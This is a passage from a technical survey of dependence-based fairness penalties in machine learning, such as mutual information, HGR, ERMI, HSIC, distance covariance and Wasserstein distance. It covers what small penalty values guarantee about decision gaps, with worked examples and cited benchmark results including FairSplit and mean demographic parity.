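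The correlation penalty detects only linear dependence. Here the rise in scores from 20 to 40 cancels the fall from 40 to 60. *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* (Grari, Ruf and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example of a variable spread evenly between −1 and 1, which has zero correlation with its own square. With a binary attribute, the correlation is zero exactly when the two groups have the same average score, so this penalty misses the same differences between groups as the penalty on average scores.

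### Mutual information

Mutual information compares the joint distribution of prediction and attribute with the distribution they would have if they were independent:

I(Ŷ; S) = Σ P(ŷ, s) log [ P(ŷ, s) / (P(ŷ) P(s)) ]

The mutual information between a model's decision and the protected attribute is zero only when the two are independent. The Prejudice Remover, a fairness penalty from 2012, adds this quantity to the loss. Counting thresholded decisions would give no gradient, so training programs usually treat the score as a probability, and a person who scores 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a positive decision and 0.3 of a negative one. *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues) extends the Prejudice Remover to several groups and fairness criteria by counting each batch this way.

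With this substitution, each cell of the estimated table depends only on a group's share of the batch and its average score, so the penalty is zero whenever the groups' average scores are equal. It would be zero in the earlier example with equal averages and a 60-point gap in decisions. In the age example it is 0.073 instead of 0.64. Mutual information detects every kind of dependence, but here it is measured between the attribute and a decision drawn at random with the score as its probability, rather than the decision made by applying a threshold to the score.

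Small groups are a second difficulty because their counts are noisy. Monnier and colleagues found weaker results for under-represented groups on the Adult dataset when they used only people with a positive true label. Incremona, Pozzi and colleagues also use scores as probabilities in *A differentiable and uncertainty-aware mutual information regularizer for bias mitigation*. They smooth the counts with a kernel and repeat the predictions with parts of the network randomly switched off, to account for the model's uncertainty.

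Another approach, MINE, trains a second network to estimate the ratio between the joint and independent distributions. Incremona and colleagues note that such estimates often have high variance and need careful tuning. They are also lower bounds, so an inaccurate second network can make the penalty low while the true dependence remains high.

### Maximal correlation

The Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi (HGR) maximal correlation is the largest Pearson correlation obtainable by transforming each variable first:

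HGR(A, S) = max over f and g of corr(f(A), g(S))

HGR lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 only if the variables are independent, and 1 if some transformation of one always equals some transformation of the other. In the age example, g can be the upside-down U itself, so HGR is 1.

No program can search all possible functions, and the estimators differ in how they limit the search. When both variables take a few values, an exact answer exists. Let Q be the matrix with entries

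Q(ŷ, s) = P(ŷ, s) / √(P(ŷ) P(s))

Its singular values measure how strongly successive pairs of transformations are correlated. The largest is always 1, because it corresponds to constant functions, and the second largest is HGR. *Rényi Fair Inference* (Baharlouei, Beirami and colleagues, 2019) uses this result in training. Each step finds the singular vector that shows the most dependence, then adjusts the network to reduce that dependence. For a binary attribute, a formula replaces the search.

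They too fill the matrix with average scores. For a binary decision and two groups, the resulting penalty is

HGR² = p(1 − p) × (difference in average scores)² / (q(1 − q))

where p is one group's share and q is the overall average score. Their method can therefore miss the same differences as the mutual information penalty, although HGR in general detects any dependence.

For continuous variables, a method from 2019 estimates the densities with a Gaussian kernel on a grid and penalises the chi-squared divergence, which is an upper bound on HGR². Grari and colleagues object that the method's standard rule for the kernel width may not suit all data. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2020), in *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning*, add that the method scales poorly with the number of attribute dimensions.

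Grari and colleagues instead train two small networks to act as f and g. On each batch, these networks raise the correlation between their standardised outputs, and the main network then lowers it. This removes the grid but makes training adversarial. Giuliani and Lombardi (2025) criticise the method in *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression* as slow, prone to overfitting and liable to give different results on repeated runs.

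HGR inherently overfits finite samples. If everyone in a batch has a different age, some function g maps each age to that person's score, so the correlation is 1 even when score and age are unrelated. Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi (2023), in *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML*, point out that any usable estimate therefore depends on how the estimator restricts f and g. In kernel and neural estimators, the grid, kernel width or network architecture imposes this restriction implicitly.

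Giuliani and Lombardi make the restriction explicit by using polynomials of a chosen degree. Degree 2 in age is enough to capture the upside-down U, and going beyond about degree 3 added little on their three datasets. A faster version transforms only one variable at a time, which reduces the calculation to ordinary least squares, but it can miss patterns that appear only when both variables are transformed.

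### Exponential Rényi mutual information

Exponential Rényi mutual information (ERMI) uses all the singular values of Q instead of only the second:

ERMI = Σ P(ŷ, s)² / (P(ŷ) P(s)) − 1 = tr(QᵀQ) − 1

This is the chi-squared divergence again. *Dr. FERMI* (Baharlouei and Razaviyayn, 2023) omits the −1 from the formula, which leaves the gradient unchanged but makes the value under independence 1 instead of 0.

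ERMI is never smaller than HGR², since it adds the squares of the remaining singular values. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) notes that the two are equal when both variables are binary, but one binary variable is enough, because Q then has only two singular values. When both variables take more than two values, ERMI can be much larger than HGR². For two normally distributed variables with correlation 0.5, HGR² is 0.25 and the chi-squared divergence is 0.33; at a correlation of 0.9, they are 0.81 and 4.26. Grari and colleagues warn that penalizing the larger quantity may punish useful models too heavily.

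ERMI is also an upper bound on mutual information, and for weak dependence it is about twice as large. When the scores in the age example are treated as probabilities, ERMI is 0.145 and mutual information is 0.073. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021) uses ERMI to control the largest demographic parity violation across groups. Estimating ERMI from a batch gives a biased result, but *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning* (2022) notes that the bias disappears as the sample grows.

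Because ERMI divides by P(s), each group contributes to it in proportion to its share of the data, whereas under HSIC each group contributes in proportion to the square of its share. A group that makes up 1% of the data still has little influence on ERMI, but far more than it has on HSIC.

### Whether HSIC needs normalising

Baharlouei and colleagues raise two objections to HSIC as a fairness penalty. The first is that it can be zero for strongly dependent variables. This can happen with the linear kernels discussed earlier, but not with characteristic kernels. They partly concede this when they mention that universal kernels would help but require more computation.

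Their second objection is that HSIC is not normalised. An HGR of 1 means complete dependence, but an HSIC of 0.030 means nothing without the kernels, their widths and the group sizes. The usual reply is to normalise it, most simply by dividing as a correlation does:

normalised HSIC = HSIC(A, S) / √(HSIC(A, A) × HSIC(S, S))

Normalised HSIC lies between 0 and 1, and in the age example it is 0.26. If the network's scores move from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.45 and 0.55, ordinary HSIC falls from 0.030 to 0.004, although every decision at a threshold of 0.5 stays the same. Normalised HSIC stays at 0.26, so squeezing the scores together does not reduce the penalty.

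The normalised value still depends on the kernel. Widening the age kernel from 20 to 200 years cuts it by a factor of about 100, though this is far less than the cut in ordinary HSIC. NOCCO, the stronger normalisation that Li and colleagues used, removes this sensitivity if its stabilising constant, ε, is close to zero. For the three ages it then equals 1, the same as ERMI. But in a batch of 256 people with distinct scores and ages, it approaches 255 whether or not scores and ages are related, which is a form of the overfitting problem that HGR has. A larger ε prevents this but makes the value depend on kernel width again.

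Giuliani and colleagues criticize HGR for being insensitive to scale. If a model's predictions are insurance prices, halving the price difference between young and old customers makes the outcome less unequal, but HGR does not change. Their alternative, GeDI, is sensitive to scale. It fits the prediction using functions of the attribute, chosen by the user, and sums the absolute values of the fitted coefficients. If the fit is a straight line in age, GeDI is the size of the fitted change in prediction per year of age, which is zero for the upside-down U. Adding a squared term lets GeDI detect the pattern. GeDI does not detect differences in spread, which HGR can.

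Whether to normalise therefore depends on how people will use the predictions. When a threshold turns scores into decisions, shrinking all the differences in scores may leave the decisions unchanged, and a normalised penalty is harder to satisfy this way. An unnormalised penalty, which falls as the differences shrink, makes more sense when the size of the prediction is itself the outcome.

### Distance covariance and energy distance

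Distance covariance asks whether people who are far apart in the attribute also tend to be far apart in score. Its square has the same form as HSIC, with distances in place of kernels:

dCov² = E[|a − a′| |s − s′|] + E[|a − a′|] E[|s − s′|] − 2E[|a − a′| |s − s″|]

Squared distance covariance is zero only under independence. Its batch estimate has the same form as that of HSIC, with matrices of pairwise distances in place of the kernel matrices. It equals HSIC with the kernel |a| + |a′| − |a − a′| on each variable, because centring removes the first two terms and the minus signs on the two distance matrices cancel. This kernel has no width to choose.

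Distance covariance depends on the units of measurement, so measuring age in months instead of years multiplies it by 12, from 0.79 to 9.5 in the example. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (Lee, Antonio and colleagues, 2025) warns that the penalty weight must be chosen afresh for each dataset. It suggests first training a model without a penalty, then using the ratio of that model's prediction loss to its distance covariance as the starting weight. Dividing by the two distance variances gives distance correlation, which has no units and equals 0.56 here.

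Energy distance is the version for two groups:

energy distance = 2E|a − b| − E|a − a′| − E|b − b′|

Energy distance is MMD² with the same distance-based kernel. For a binary attribute coded 0 and 1, dCov² is 2p²(1 − p)² times the energy distance, where p is one group's share of the data. Distance covariance therefore gives little weight to small groups, as HSIC does. Energy distance does not depend on the groups' shares, and it has an estimator whose gradient is unbiased even in small batches.

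### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average amount by which scores would have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. Because scores are single numbers, it can be computed by sorting both groups, pairing scores of equal rank, and averaging the absolute differences. If the groups differ in size, scores are compared at matching percentiles instead.

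In the earlier example, two men score 0.55 and two women score 0.35 and 0.75. Each man's score differs from each woman's by 0.2, so the distance is 0.2. Raising the lower woman's score reduces the distance at a constant rate until she reaches 0.55. A narrow Gaussian kernel would give almost no gradient across the same gap in scores.

The distance is zero only if the groups have the same distribution. Incremona and colleagues suggest that it may be less sensitive to other statistical relations. With two groups, any dependence between score and attribute is a difference between the groups' distributions, so the distance doesn't miss any. A continuous attribute, however, must first be cut into bands, and the result can depend heavily on the cuts. In the age example, comparing 20-year-olds with 60-year-olds gives a distance of zero. Small batches also inflate the estimate, since two random samples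 from one distribution rarely match exactly.

### Cauchy-Schwarz divergence

The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence compares the overlap of two densities, p and q, with the overlap of each density with itself:

D = −log [ (∫pq)² / (∫p² ∫q²) ]

The estimate in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* uses the same three averages as MMD. If W₀ and W₁ are the average kernel similarities within the two groups and B is the average between them, then

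MMD² = W₀ + W₁ − 2B

D = log W₀ + log W₁ − 2 log B

MMD is the distance between the average feature lists μ₀ and μ₁, while D is −2 times the logarithm of the cosine of the angle between them. For the two men and two women above, with σ = 0.2, the average kernel values are 1 and 0.5677 within the groups and 0.6065 between them. This gives an MMD² of 0.355, an angle of about 36 degrees, and a D of 0.434. With a characteristic kernel, both penalties are zero only when the distributions are identical.

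*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* claims that its penalty gives "tighter bounds" than MMD, Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and the difference in average scores. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between two densities. The paper proves that D between two normal distributions is no larger than the KL divergence in either direction. For example, if both have the same mean but standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.15, D is 0.26 and the KL divergence is 0.65 or 2.90, depending on direction.

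The proof does not cover MMD. To compare D with MMD, the paper argues that an angle does not depend on the lengths of the feature lists, and it treats those lengths as artefacts of scale. But a feature list is longer when a group's scores are closer together, and a difference in spread can produce a real gap in decisions, as it does for these two men and two women. D can also be larger than MMD². When everyone aged 40 scores 0.7 and everyone else scores 0.3, D is 4.0 and MMD² is 1.73. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD² can never exceed 2.

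The fact that D is at most the KL divergence does not support the paper's argument, because a smaller penalty value is not in itself an advantage. Half the KL divergence is also smaller than the KL divergence, but using it as the penalty is equivalent to halving λ. A useful guarantee has to limit the fairness gap when the penalty is low. The inequality ensures that D is low when the KL divergence is low, but not the reverse, so guarantees that rely on a low KL divergence do not carry over to D.

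A better argument for the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty is its gradient. If everyone in one group has the same score and everyone in the other has a score d away, D is d²/σ², so its gradient grows with the distance. The gradient of MMD² shrinks towards zero once d is well above σ. At d = 0.4 and σ = 0.2, the gradient of D is 20 and that of MMD² is 2.7. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty can therefore pull distant groups together when MMD has little effect, although with a narrow kernel its gradient may be large enough to destabilise training. The paper also reports smaller equal opportunity gaps with this penalty than with MMD or HSIC on several datasets.

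### Continuous attributes and combinations of attributes

The earlier example, in which a model favours white men and Black women but has equal averages by sex and by race, is known as fairness gerrymandering. A sum of per-attribute penalties can miss it, whichever dependence measure it uses, because every term can be zero.

Measures built on counts or group comparisons can treat every combination of attributes as a separate group. Baharlouei and colleagues merged two binary attributes into one with four values, and Monnier and colleagues applied their penalty to eight groups on the Adult dataset. But the number of groups multiplies quickly. Two sexes, four ethnic groups and three age bands make 24 combinations, so a batch of 256 has about 11 people per combination on average, and far fewer in the rare ones. A penalty that compares every pair of groups would need 276 comparisons.

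The choice of measure also determines how much each combination counts. Monnier and colleagues compared their penalty with an earlier one on 20 groups. Near the strongest setting, their penalty left less mutual information (0.0045 against 0.0054) but a larger sum of differences between each group's positive rate and the overall rate (0.19 against 0.08). Mutual information weights each group by its share, whereas the sum counts all groups equally. The earlier penalty also reduced accuracy to 60%, against 79% for theirs.

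Distance covariance, like HSIC, does not require dividing people into groups. Lee, Antonio and colleagues use it to handle sex, ethnicity and exact age together on COMPAS. They first show that coarse categories can hide disparities, since a penalty that compared only white and non-white defendants left gaps between men and women and among the non-white groups.

They then test two penalties on all three attributes. Concatenated distance covariance (CCdCov) puts each person's attributes into one list and measures the dependence between that list and the prediction. Joint distance covariance (JdCov) measures dependence among all the variables, including between the attributes themselves. The table shows averages over ten runs on validation data. Disparity is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far the groups' prediction distributions are from the overall distribution. Error is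 the ranked probability score. Lower is better for both.

| λ | CCdCov: disparity | CCdCov: error | JdCov: disparity | JdCov: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.194 | 0.2152 | 0.194 | 0.2152 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.2169 | 0.029 | 0.2199 |
| 40 | 0.024 | 0.2215 | 0.019 | 0.2242 |
| 80 | 0.021 | 0.2239 | 0.020 | 0.2265 |

With mild penalties, JdCov gave slightly better accuracy for the same disparity, but its disparity rose again as λ increased beyond 40. Lee, Antonio and colleagues attribute this instability to a large λ multiplying terms that training cannot bring to zero. Age and ethnicity are related in COMPAS, and changing the predictions cannot remove that relationship. JdCov therefore never fell below about 0.006, while CCdCov fell from 0.0133 to 0.0004.

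Combining attributes into one list makes the distance between two people depend on the attributes' units. If age is in years and sex is coded as 0 or 1, two people aged 20 and 60 are 40 apart if they have the same sex and 40.01 apart if they do not, so sex hardly affects the penalty. Rescaling the attributes to similar ranges corrects this, but the scales still determine the relative weight of each attribute in the penalty. The same applies to a Gaussian kernel on a list of attributes.

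## What a small penalty guarantees about the fairness gap

With a characteristic kernel, a penalty of exactly zero means that score and attribute are independent, so the groups have equal positive rates at every threshold. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) calls this condition strong demographic parity, to distinguish it from equal rates at one threshold, which may not hold at another. In practice the penalty settles at a small positive value, which does not guarantee a small gap in thresholded decisions, although users take it as evidence of one.

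### A small MMD with a gap of 100 points

A small MMD² between men's and women's scores doesn't guarantee that the two groups get positive decisions at similar rates. The examples here use a decision threshold of 0.5 and the Gaussian kernel exp(−d²/0.01), where d is the distance between two scores. The kernel's width is at the narrow end of the range that worked best for Prost and colleagues on the Adult dataset. If every man scores 0.51 and every woman 0.49, the kernel value between the groups is exp(−0.04) = 0.961, so MMD² is 2 − 2 × 0.961 = 0.078, but every man gets a positive decision and no woman does. If every man instead scores 0.95 and every woman 0.60, MMD² is almost 2, its upper limit, but everyone gets a positive decision.

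| | Men 0.51, women 0.49 | Men 0.95, women 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| MMD² | 0.078 | 2.0 |
| Difference in average scores | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Decision gap at threshold 0.5 | 100 points | 0 |
| Decision gap averaged over all thresholds | 2 points | 35 points |
| Largest decision gap at any threshold | 100 points | 100 points |

Moving the first pair of scores to 0.501 and 0.499 cuts MMD² to 0.0008 but leaves the gap at 100 points. So no formula that uses MMD alone can guarantee a gap below 100 points, however low the penalty. The same is true of HSIC, because for a binary attribute it equals MMD² times a constant.

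Real networks do not give everyone in a group the same score, so real failures are milder. *Fairness-aware Classification* (2018) constructs a small dataset on which a surrogate linear in the distance from the decision boundary shows no difference between the groups, although their actual positive rates differ by 25 percentage points.

### Why a kernel penalty does not control a step

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, describe many fairness criteria as comparisons of the two groups' averages of some test function, f. If f is a weighted sum of the kernel's features, then

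| average of f for men − average of f for women | ≤ ‖f‖ × MMD

where the norm, ‖f‖, is the length of the list of weights. For demographic parity, f is a step function that equals 0 below the threshold and 1 above it.

A function with a small norm cannot rise quickly. With the kernel above, a function that rises from 0 at a score of 0.49 to 1 at 0.51 must have a norm of at least 1/√0.078, or about 3.6. If the same rise happens between 0.499 and 0.501, the norm must be at least 35. A step function rises from 0 to 1 at a single point, so no finite norm is large enough, and the inequality does not limit the decision gap.

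For the difference in average scores, the test function is the score itself. With a linear kernel its norm is 1, and MMD equals the difference exactly. With a Gaussian kernel, as before, some weighted sum of features comes within any chosen tolerance ε of it. If that sum has norm M, then

difference in average scores ≤ 2ε + M × MMD

Fixing a small ε and then reducing MMD makes the right-hand side as small as desired. This argument fails for a step function, because every continuous function differs from it by at least ½ somewhere near the threshold. 2ε is then at least 1, so the bound allows a gap of 100 percentage points.

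A guarantee that two groups have similar average scores may still allow a large gap in the decisions they receive. In *Retiring ΔDP*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the Adult dataset with a penalty on the difference in average scores between men and women. That difference fell from 25.9 to 1.3 points, but the gap in decisions fell only from 21.8 to 15.6.

### Metrics that do not depend on one threshold

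To evaluate models without fixing a threshold, Han and colleagues proposed the area between the cumulative curves (ABCC):

ABCC = ∫₀¹ | F₀(t) − F₁(t) | dt

Here F₀(t) and F₁(t) are the shares of each group that score t or less. The difference between them is the demographic parity gap at threshold t, so ABCC is the average gap over all thresholds from 0 to 1. In the table above, ABCC is 2 points for scores of 0.51 and 0.49 because few thresholds fall between them.

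ABCC is also the Wasserstein-1 distance between the groups' scores, so a Wasserstein penalty minimises this average directly. Energy distance equals twice the average squared gap, so ABCC is at most the square root of half the energy distance.

An average over thresholds can hide a large gap at the threshold in use. Jin, Li and Feng (2024), in *On the Maximal Local Disparity of Fairness-Aware Classifiers*, therefore measure the largest gap at any threshold, which they call MCDP. They compared two models on Adult:

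| Model | Average gap (ABCC) | Largest gap (MCDP) |
|---|---|---|
| FairMixup, an earlier fairness method | 6.6 points | 24.0 points |
| DiffMCDP, their own method | 7.2 points | 13.6 points |

DiffMCDP replaces the step with a steep S-shaped curve, finds the threshold with the largest approximate gap in each batch, and penalises the gap there. MCDP can be large merely because many people have nearly the same score. Jin and colleagues offer a smoothed version, MCDP(ε), which counts a gap only if it persists across a range of thresholds about 2ε wide. If every man scores 0.51 and every woman 0.49, MCDP is 100 percentage points, but MCDP(0.02) is zero. A value of zero is reasonable if the threshold is still undecided, but misleading if the threshold is 0.5, which all of the men and none of the women would pass.

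How far the largest gap can exceed the average depends on how tightly the scores are bunched. Suppose one group's scores have a density of at most C, so that an interval of width w holds at most a share Cw of the group. If the gap is D at some threshold, then moving the threshold in one direction closes it at a rate of at most C. The area between the curves therefore contains a triangle of height D and base D/C, which gives

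D ≤ √(2C × ABCC)

With C = 2 and an average gap of 1 point, the gap at the worst threshold can reach 20 points. If everyone in a group has the same score, no finite C exists, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* derives a guarantee for S-shaped surrogates by requiring scores to lie far from the threshold. If each person's smoothed decision is within γ of the actual decision, each group's smoothed rate is within γ of its actual positive rate. A smoothed gap of ε then means an actual gap of at most ε + 2γ. MMD and HSIC penalties do not keep scores away from the threshold, so users have to check this condition after training.

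Penalties that compare densities, and ignore how far apart the scores are, do limit the gap at every threshold. Han and colleagues also define the area between the two density curves (ABPC), and the decision gap cannot exceed half of this area. ERMI limits the gap too, because turning scores into decisions cannot increase ERMI, and for a binary decision it is at least 4p(1 − p) times the squared gap, where p is one group's share of the data. With groups of equal size, an ERMI of 0.01 therefore limits the gap to 10 percentage points.

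These measures are difficult to estimate. Densities are harder to estimate than cumulative curves, and the mean squared error of the ABPC estimate shrinks more slowly than ABCC's as the sample grows. The ERMI limit also fails when the training program treats scores as probabilities, because ERMI then depends only on the groups' average scores.

### The FairSplit bound

The theorem that Shkabrii and colleagues prove for FairSplit is a guarantee about averages, specifically average logits. They define the demographic parity gap as the largest distance between two groups' mean logits, and prove that

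gap in mean logits ≤ c × B × √(K d) × √HSIC

Here d is the number of hidden features the classifier uses, K is its number of outputs, and B is the largest absolute weight in its final layer, which must be linear. HSIC is computed between those features and the sensitive attribute, with linear kernels on both. The constant c depends on the groups' shares of the data.

For two groups with shares p and 1 − p, c follows from the earlier relation HSIC = p²(1 − p)² × MMD². With a linear kernel on the logits, MMD is the distance, D, between the groups' mean logits. FairSplit codes the attribute with one indicator column per group, which doubles HSIC to 2p²(1 − p)²D². Solving for D gives

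D = √HSIC / (√2 p(1 − p)), which makes c = 1 / (√2 p(1 − p))

| Share of the smaller group | c |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 |
| 20% | 4.4 |
| 10% | 7.9 |
| 5% | 14.9 |
| 1% | 71.4 |

As one group becomes rarer, HSIC shrinks, so the same HSIC value allows a larger difference and the constant grows. With two groups this step is an equality, so the slack comes from moving from logits back to hidden features. The final layer can enlarge the covariance with the attribute by a factor of at most the overall size of its weights, which is at most B√(Kd).

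After training, Shkabrii and colleagues computed the bound and the actual gap in mean logits on test data. The bound was 2.0 times the gap on Adult, 2.4 times on CelebA, 5.5 times on UTKFace and 14.3 times on COMPAS, where the smallest of four groups made up 5% of the data.

This theorem does not provide a guarantee about decisions, for two reasons. First, mean logits can match across groups when decisions do not, just as average scores can. Second, FairSplit trains with a normalised penalty and a Gaussian kernel on the features, whereas the theorem uses unnormalised HSIC with linear kernels. If the training penalty is zero, the linear HSIC is also zero, but the theorem does not relate small values of one to small values of the other.

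### How FairSplit performs

FairSplit gives its classifier only the hidden features that vary less among people with the same label than among people in the same group, and sets the rest aside. It repeats this comparison on every batch and averages over time. Extra loss terms make the features given to the classifier more uniform within each class and the rest more uniform within each group.

For each method in the comparison below, Shkabrii and colleagues chose the setting with the smallest decision gap among those that kept at least 95% of the unpenalised network's average precision on validation data. Average precision summarises how well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones. All values are percentages or percentage points, averaged over five runs.

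| Dataset and method | Gap at 0.5 | Average gap (ABCC) | Largest gap (MCDP) | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, no penalty | 52.8 | 35.9 | 53.4 | 84.5 |
| CelebA, HSIC on predictions | 23.9 | 13.6 | 27.0 | 81.3 |
| CelebA, DiffMCDP | 20.4 | 14.4 | 22.3 | 80.6 |
| CelebA, FairSplit | 18.3 | 9.4 | 19.6 | 80.4 |
| Adult, no penalty | 19.4 | 18.7 | 36.6 | 76.7 |
| Adult, HSIC on predictions | 1.9 | 4.1 | 11.2 | 73.0 |
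| Adult, DiffMCDP | 3.0 | 4.3 | 11.0 | 73.6 |
| Adult, FairSplit | 1.0 | 2.4 | 19.8 | 72.9 |

On Adult, FairSplit has the smallest gap at a threshold of 0.5 and the smallest average gap, but its gap at the worst threshold is almost 20 points. Its scores cluster in a narrow range below 0.5, and a small average gap guarantees least when scores are this concentrated. If a bank used this model to pick the top fifth of applicants instead of everyone above 0.5, the gap could be very different from the one in the first column.

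FairSplit's advantage on CelebA comes partly from the separate set of features. Applying the HSIC penalty to the whole hidden layer cut the gap from 52.8 to 26.6 points, adding the sorting step cut it to 22.2, and adding the losses on the separated features cut it to 18.3. The number of features the classifier used fell from 512 to 334, which alone would tighten the bound by only 19% through the theorem's √d factor. The smaller number of features probably doesn't explain the improvement in fairness, since unpenalised networks on Adult had similar gaps with 32 hidden features (19.8 points) and 512 (17.5).

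The remaining features were far from independent of sex, even though the gap in decisions had fallen by two thirds. A small neural network trained to predict sex from the features that FairSplit's classifier used on CelebA reached a balanced accuracy of 94.5%, where guessing gives 50%. So the penalty mostly changed what this particular classifier could do with the information, and another classifier trained on the same features might bring the gap back. When Shkabrii and colleagues replaced the linear final layer with a nonlinear one and retrained the whole model, the gap rose from 18.3 to 23.1 points.

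The theorem's constant, c, also poorly predicts how well the method works when a group is rare. Reducing one sex to 5% of the CelebA training data raises c about fivefold, but FairSplit's decision gap stayed at 18.2 points.

### When independence asks for too much

Some applications need less than independence. In *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel consider models that predict an amount, such as a salary to recommend. If the concern is that some groups get lower recommendations on average, equal averages are enough. Full independence also forces the spread and the extremes to match, which can reduce accuracy. They argue that in job recommendation, groups may differ in how much they value remote work or a short commute, and identical distributions could make the recommendations less useful to everyone.

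Their alternative is mean demographic parity, the criterion that Li and colleagues call fairness in expectation. They measure departures from it by

DPVar = Var( E[prediction | S] )

DPVar assigns each person the average prediction for their value of the attribute, then takes the variance of these averages across people. With two groups, it equals the penalty that Li and colleagues normalised by the attribute's features only.

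With a continuous attribute, few people share a value, so the averages have to be estimated by regression. Petrulionyte and colleagues train a second network, h, to predict the main network's output from the attribute S alone, and h has to be updated as the main network changes. One of their two methods, functional bilevel optimisation (FBO), uses a simple formula for the gradient, which pushes a person's prediction down in proportion to how far h(S) exceeds the overall average, and up if h(S) is below it. The other, iterative differentiation (ITD), takes several training steps on h and differentiates through them.

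An artificial example in the same paper shows that the weaker criterion, mean parity, can raise error much less than full independence does. The outcome depends on two inputs. The first input's average varies with the attribute, while the second input's average stays the same but its spread varies. Mean parity requires a linear model to drop only the first input, which raises its squared error from 0.03 to 1.01. Full independence requires it to drop both, which raises the error to 6.01. The example was built to make the difference large, so it doesn't show how often such large differences occur.

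The main benchmark has 21 regression datasets, which Petrulionyte and colleagues selected from 105 by fixed rules before training any fairness method. In each dataset, between 3 and 20 numerical features are treated as sensitive attributes, whether or not they really are sensitive. The rules favoured features that predict the outcome and that other features partly reveal, so that deleting them would not solve the fairness problem. At each of three limits on DPVar, the winner was the method with the lowest test error among those that met the limit on validation data. ITD won most often at all three limits. FBO came second at the tightest and loosest limits and narrowly third at the middle one.

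These results provide little evidence about whether mean parity beats full independence. The HSIC baseline was a linear model, while FBO and ITD trained neural networks, so its worse results may reflect the weaker model. The baseline also used linear kernels, so it did not penalise full dependence. Petrulionyte and colleagues explain that a Gaussian kernel would have been too computationally demanding on their largest datasets.

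The Communities and Crime dataset contains real demographic data on 1,994 American communities. The task is to predict violent crime per head, and the sensitive attribute consists of ten percentages that describe each community's race, age, immigration and English proficiency. Over most of the range of DPVar, the HSIC baseline, FBO and ITD had similar errors, which were lower than those of the other methods. Training all the HSIC models in the search took 0.58 seconds, compared with 9.4 seconds for FBO and 46.6 seconds for ITD.

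The GDP* method compresses the ten percentages into two numbers to keep memory use manageable, then estimates the average predictions by kernel smoothing. At a moderate fairness weight, FBO had a better combination of error and DPVar than GDP* in all five data splits. At the highest weight, ITD did worse than GDP* in all five.

Petrulionyte and colleagues warn against using DPVar where the whole distribution matters, and it matters when a threshold turns scores into decisions. In the earlier example, DPVar is zero because the average scores are equal, despite a 60-point gap in decisions. Mean parity suits a prediction that is itself the outcome, such as a price or a recommended salary, but it is the wrong target for a score that somebody will later threshold into a yes-or-no decision.

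## Why removing dependence can widen equalised-odds gaps

A marginal penalty can fully equalise two groups' rates of positive decisions and still leave their error rates further apart than an ordinary network would. This can happen when the groups have different base rates, as men and women do on Adult, because the identity introduced earlier ties a group's positive rate to its base rate and its true and false positive rates.

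### What equal positive rates require

If p is a group's base rate, T its true positive rate and F its false positive rate, then

positive rate = T × p + F × (1 − p)

Suppose groups A and B satisfy equalised odds, so that they share the same T and F. Subtracting B's positive rate from A's gives

difference in positive rates = (p_A − p_B) × (T − F)

Demographic parity requires this difference to be zero. If the base rates differ, a classifier can therefore satisfy both criteria only when T = F. It then accepts people with positive and negative labels at the same rate, so its decisions carry no information about the label.

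Equal base rates remove the conflict between demographic parity and equalised odds, but parity still does not imply equalised odds. Suppose both groups have a base rate of 50%. One has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and the other has rates of 70% and 30%. Both groups then have an acceptance rate of 50%. If everyone accepted has one score and everyone rejected has another, the score distributions match too. A marginal penalty is then zero and leaves the 20-point gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates unchanged.

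### Groups with base rates of 60% and 30%

Suppose groups A and B are the same size and have base rates of 60% and 30%. A perfect classifier accepts 60% of A and 30% of B. It has no gaps in error rates, but its demographic parity gap is 30 points.

To accept 45% of each group with as few mistakes as possible, the classifier must reject some qualified people in A and accept some unqualified people in B. A's true positive rate falls to 0.45/0.6 = 75%, while B's stays at 100%. B's false positive rate rises to 0.15/0.7 = 21%, while A's stays at zero. Enforcing parity therefore creates a 25-point gap in true positive rates and a 21-point gap in false positive rates, both of which were previously zero.

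Any common rate from 30% to 60% lowers accuracy from 100% to 85%, but the rate determines which error gap appears.

| Common positive rate | True positive rates, A and B | Gap | False positive rates, A and B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50%, 100% | 50 points | 0%, 0% | 0 |
| 45% | 75%, 100% | 25 points | 0%, 21% | 21 points |
| 60% | 100%, 100% | 0 | 0%, 43% | 43 points |

In the last row, the equal opportunity gap is zero but the equalised odds gap is 43 points, so reporting only equal opportunity would hide the second gap.

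### Why a gap can close and then reopen

Real, imperfect classifiers usually start with gaps in the other direction. The group with the higher base rate tends to get higher scores, so both its true and false positive rates are higher, as they are for Black defendants in the COMPAS table. A marginal penalty lowers that group's scores relative to the other's, which at first narrows the error gaps.

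Suppose the base rates stay the same and the classifier relies on one test result. In both groups, results are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 for people with a positive label and −1 for those with a negative one. The classifier has a separate threshold for each group, initially the most accurate one. As λ grows, the thresholds move to reduce the parity gap with the least possible loss of accuracy. The differences below are A minus B, in percentage points.

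| Demographic parity gap | Difference in true positive rates | Difference in false positive rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34.7 (no penalty) | +16.8 | +13.5 | 85.4% |
| 20.4 | 0 | 0 | 84.3% |
| 11.2 | −10.0 | −8.1 | 82.5% |
| 0 | −21.5 | −17.4 | 79.5% |

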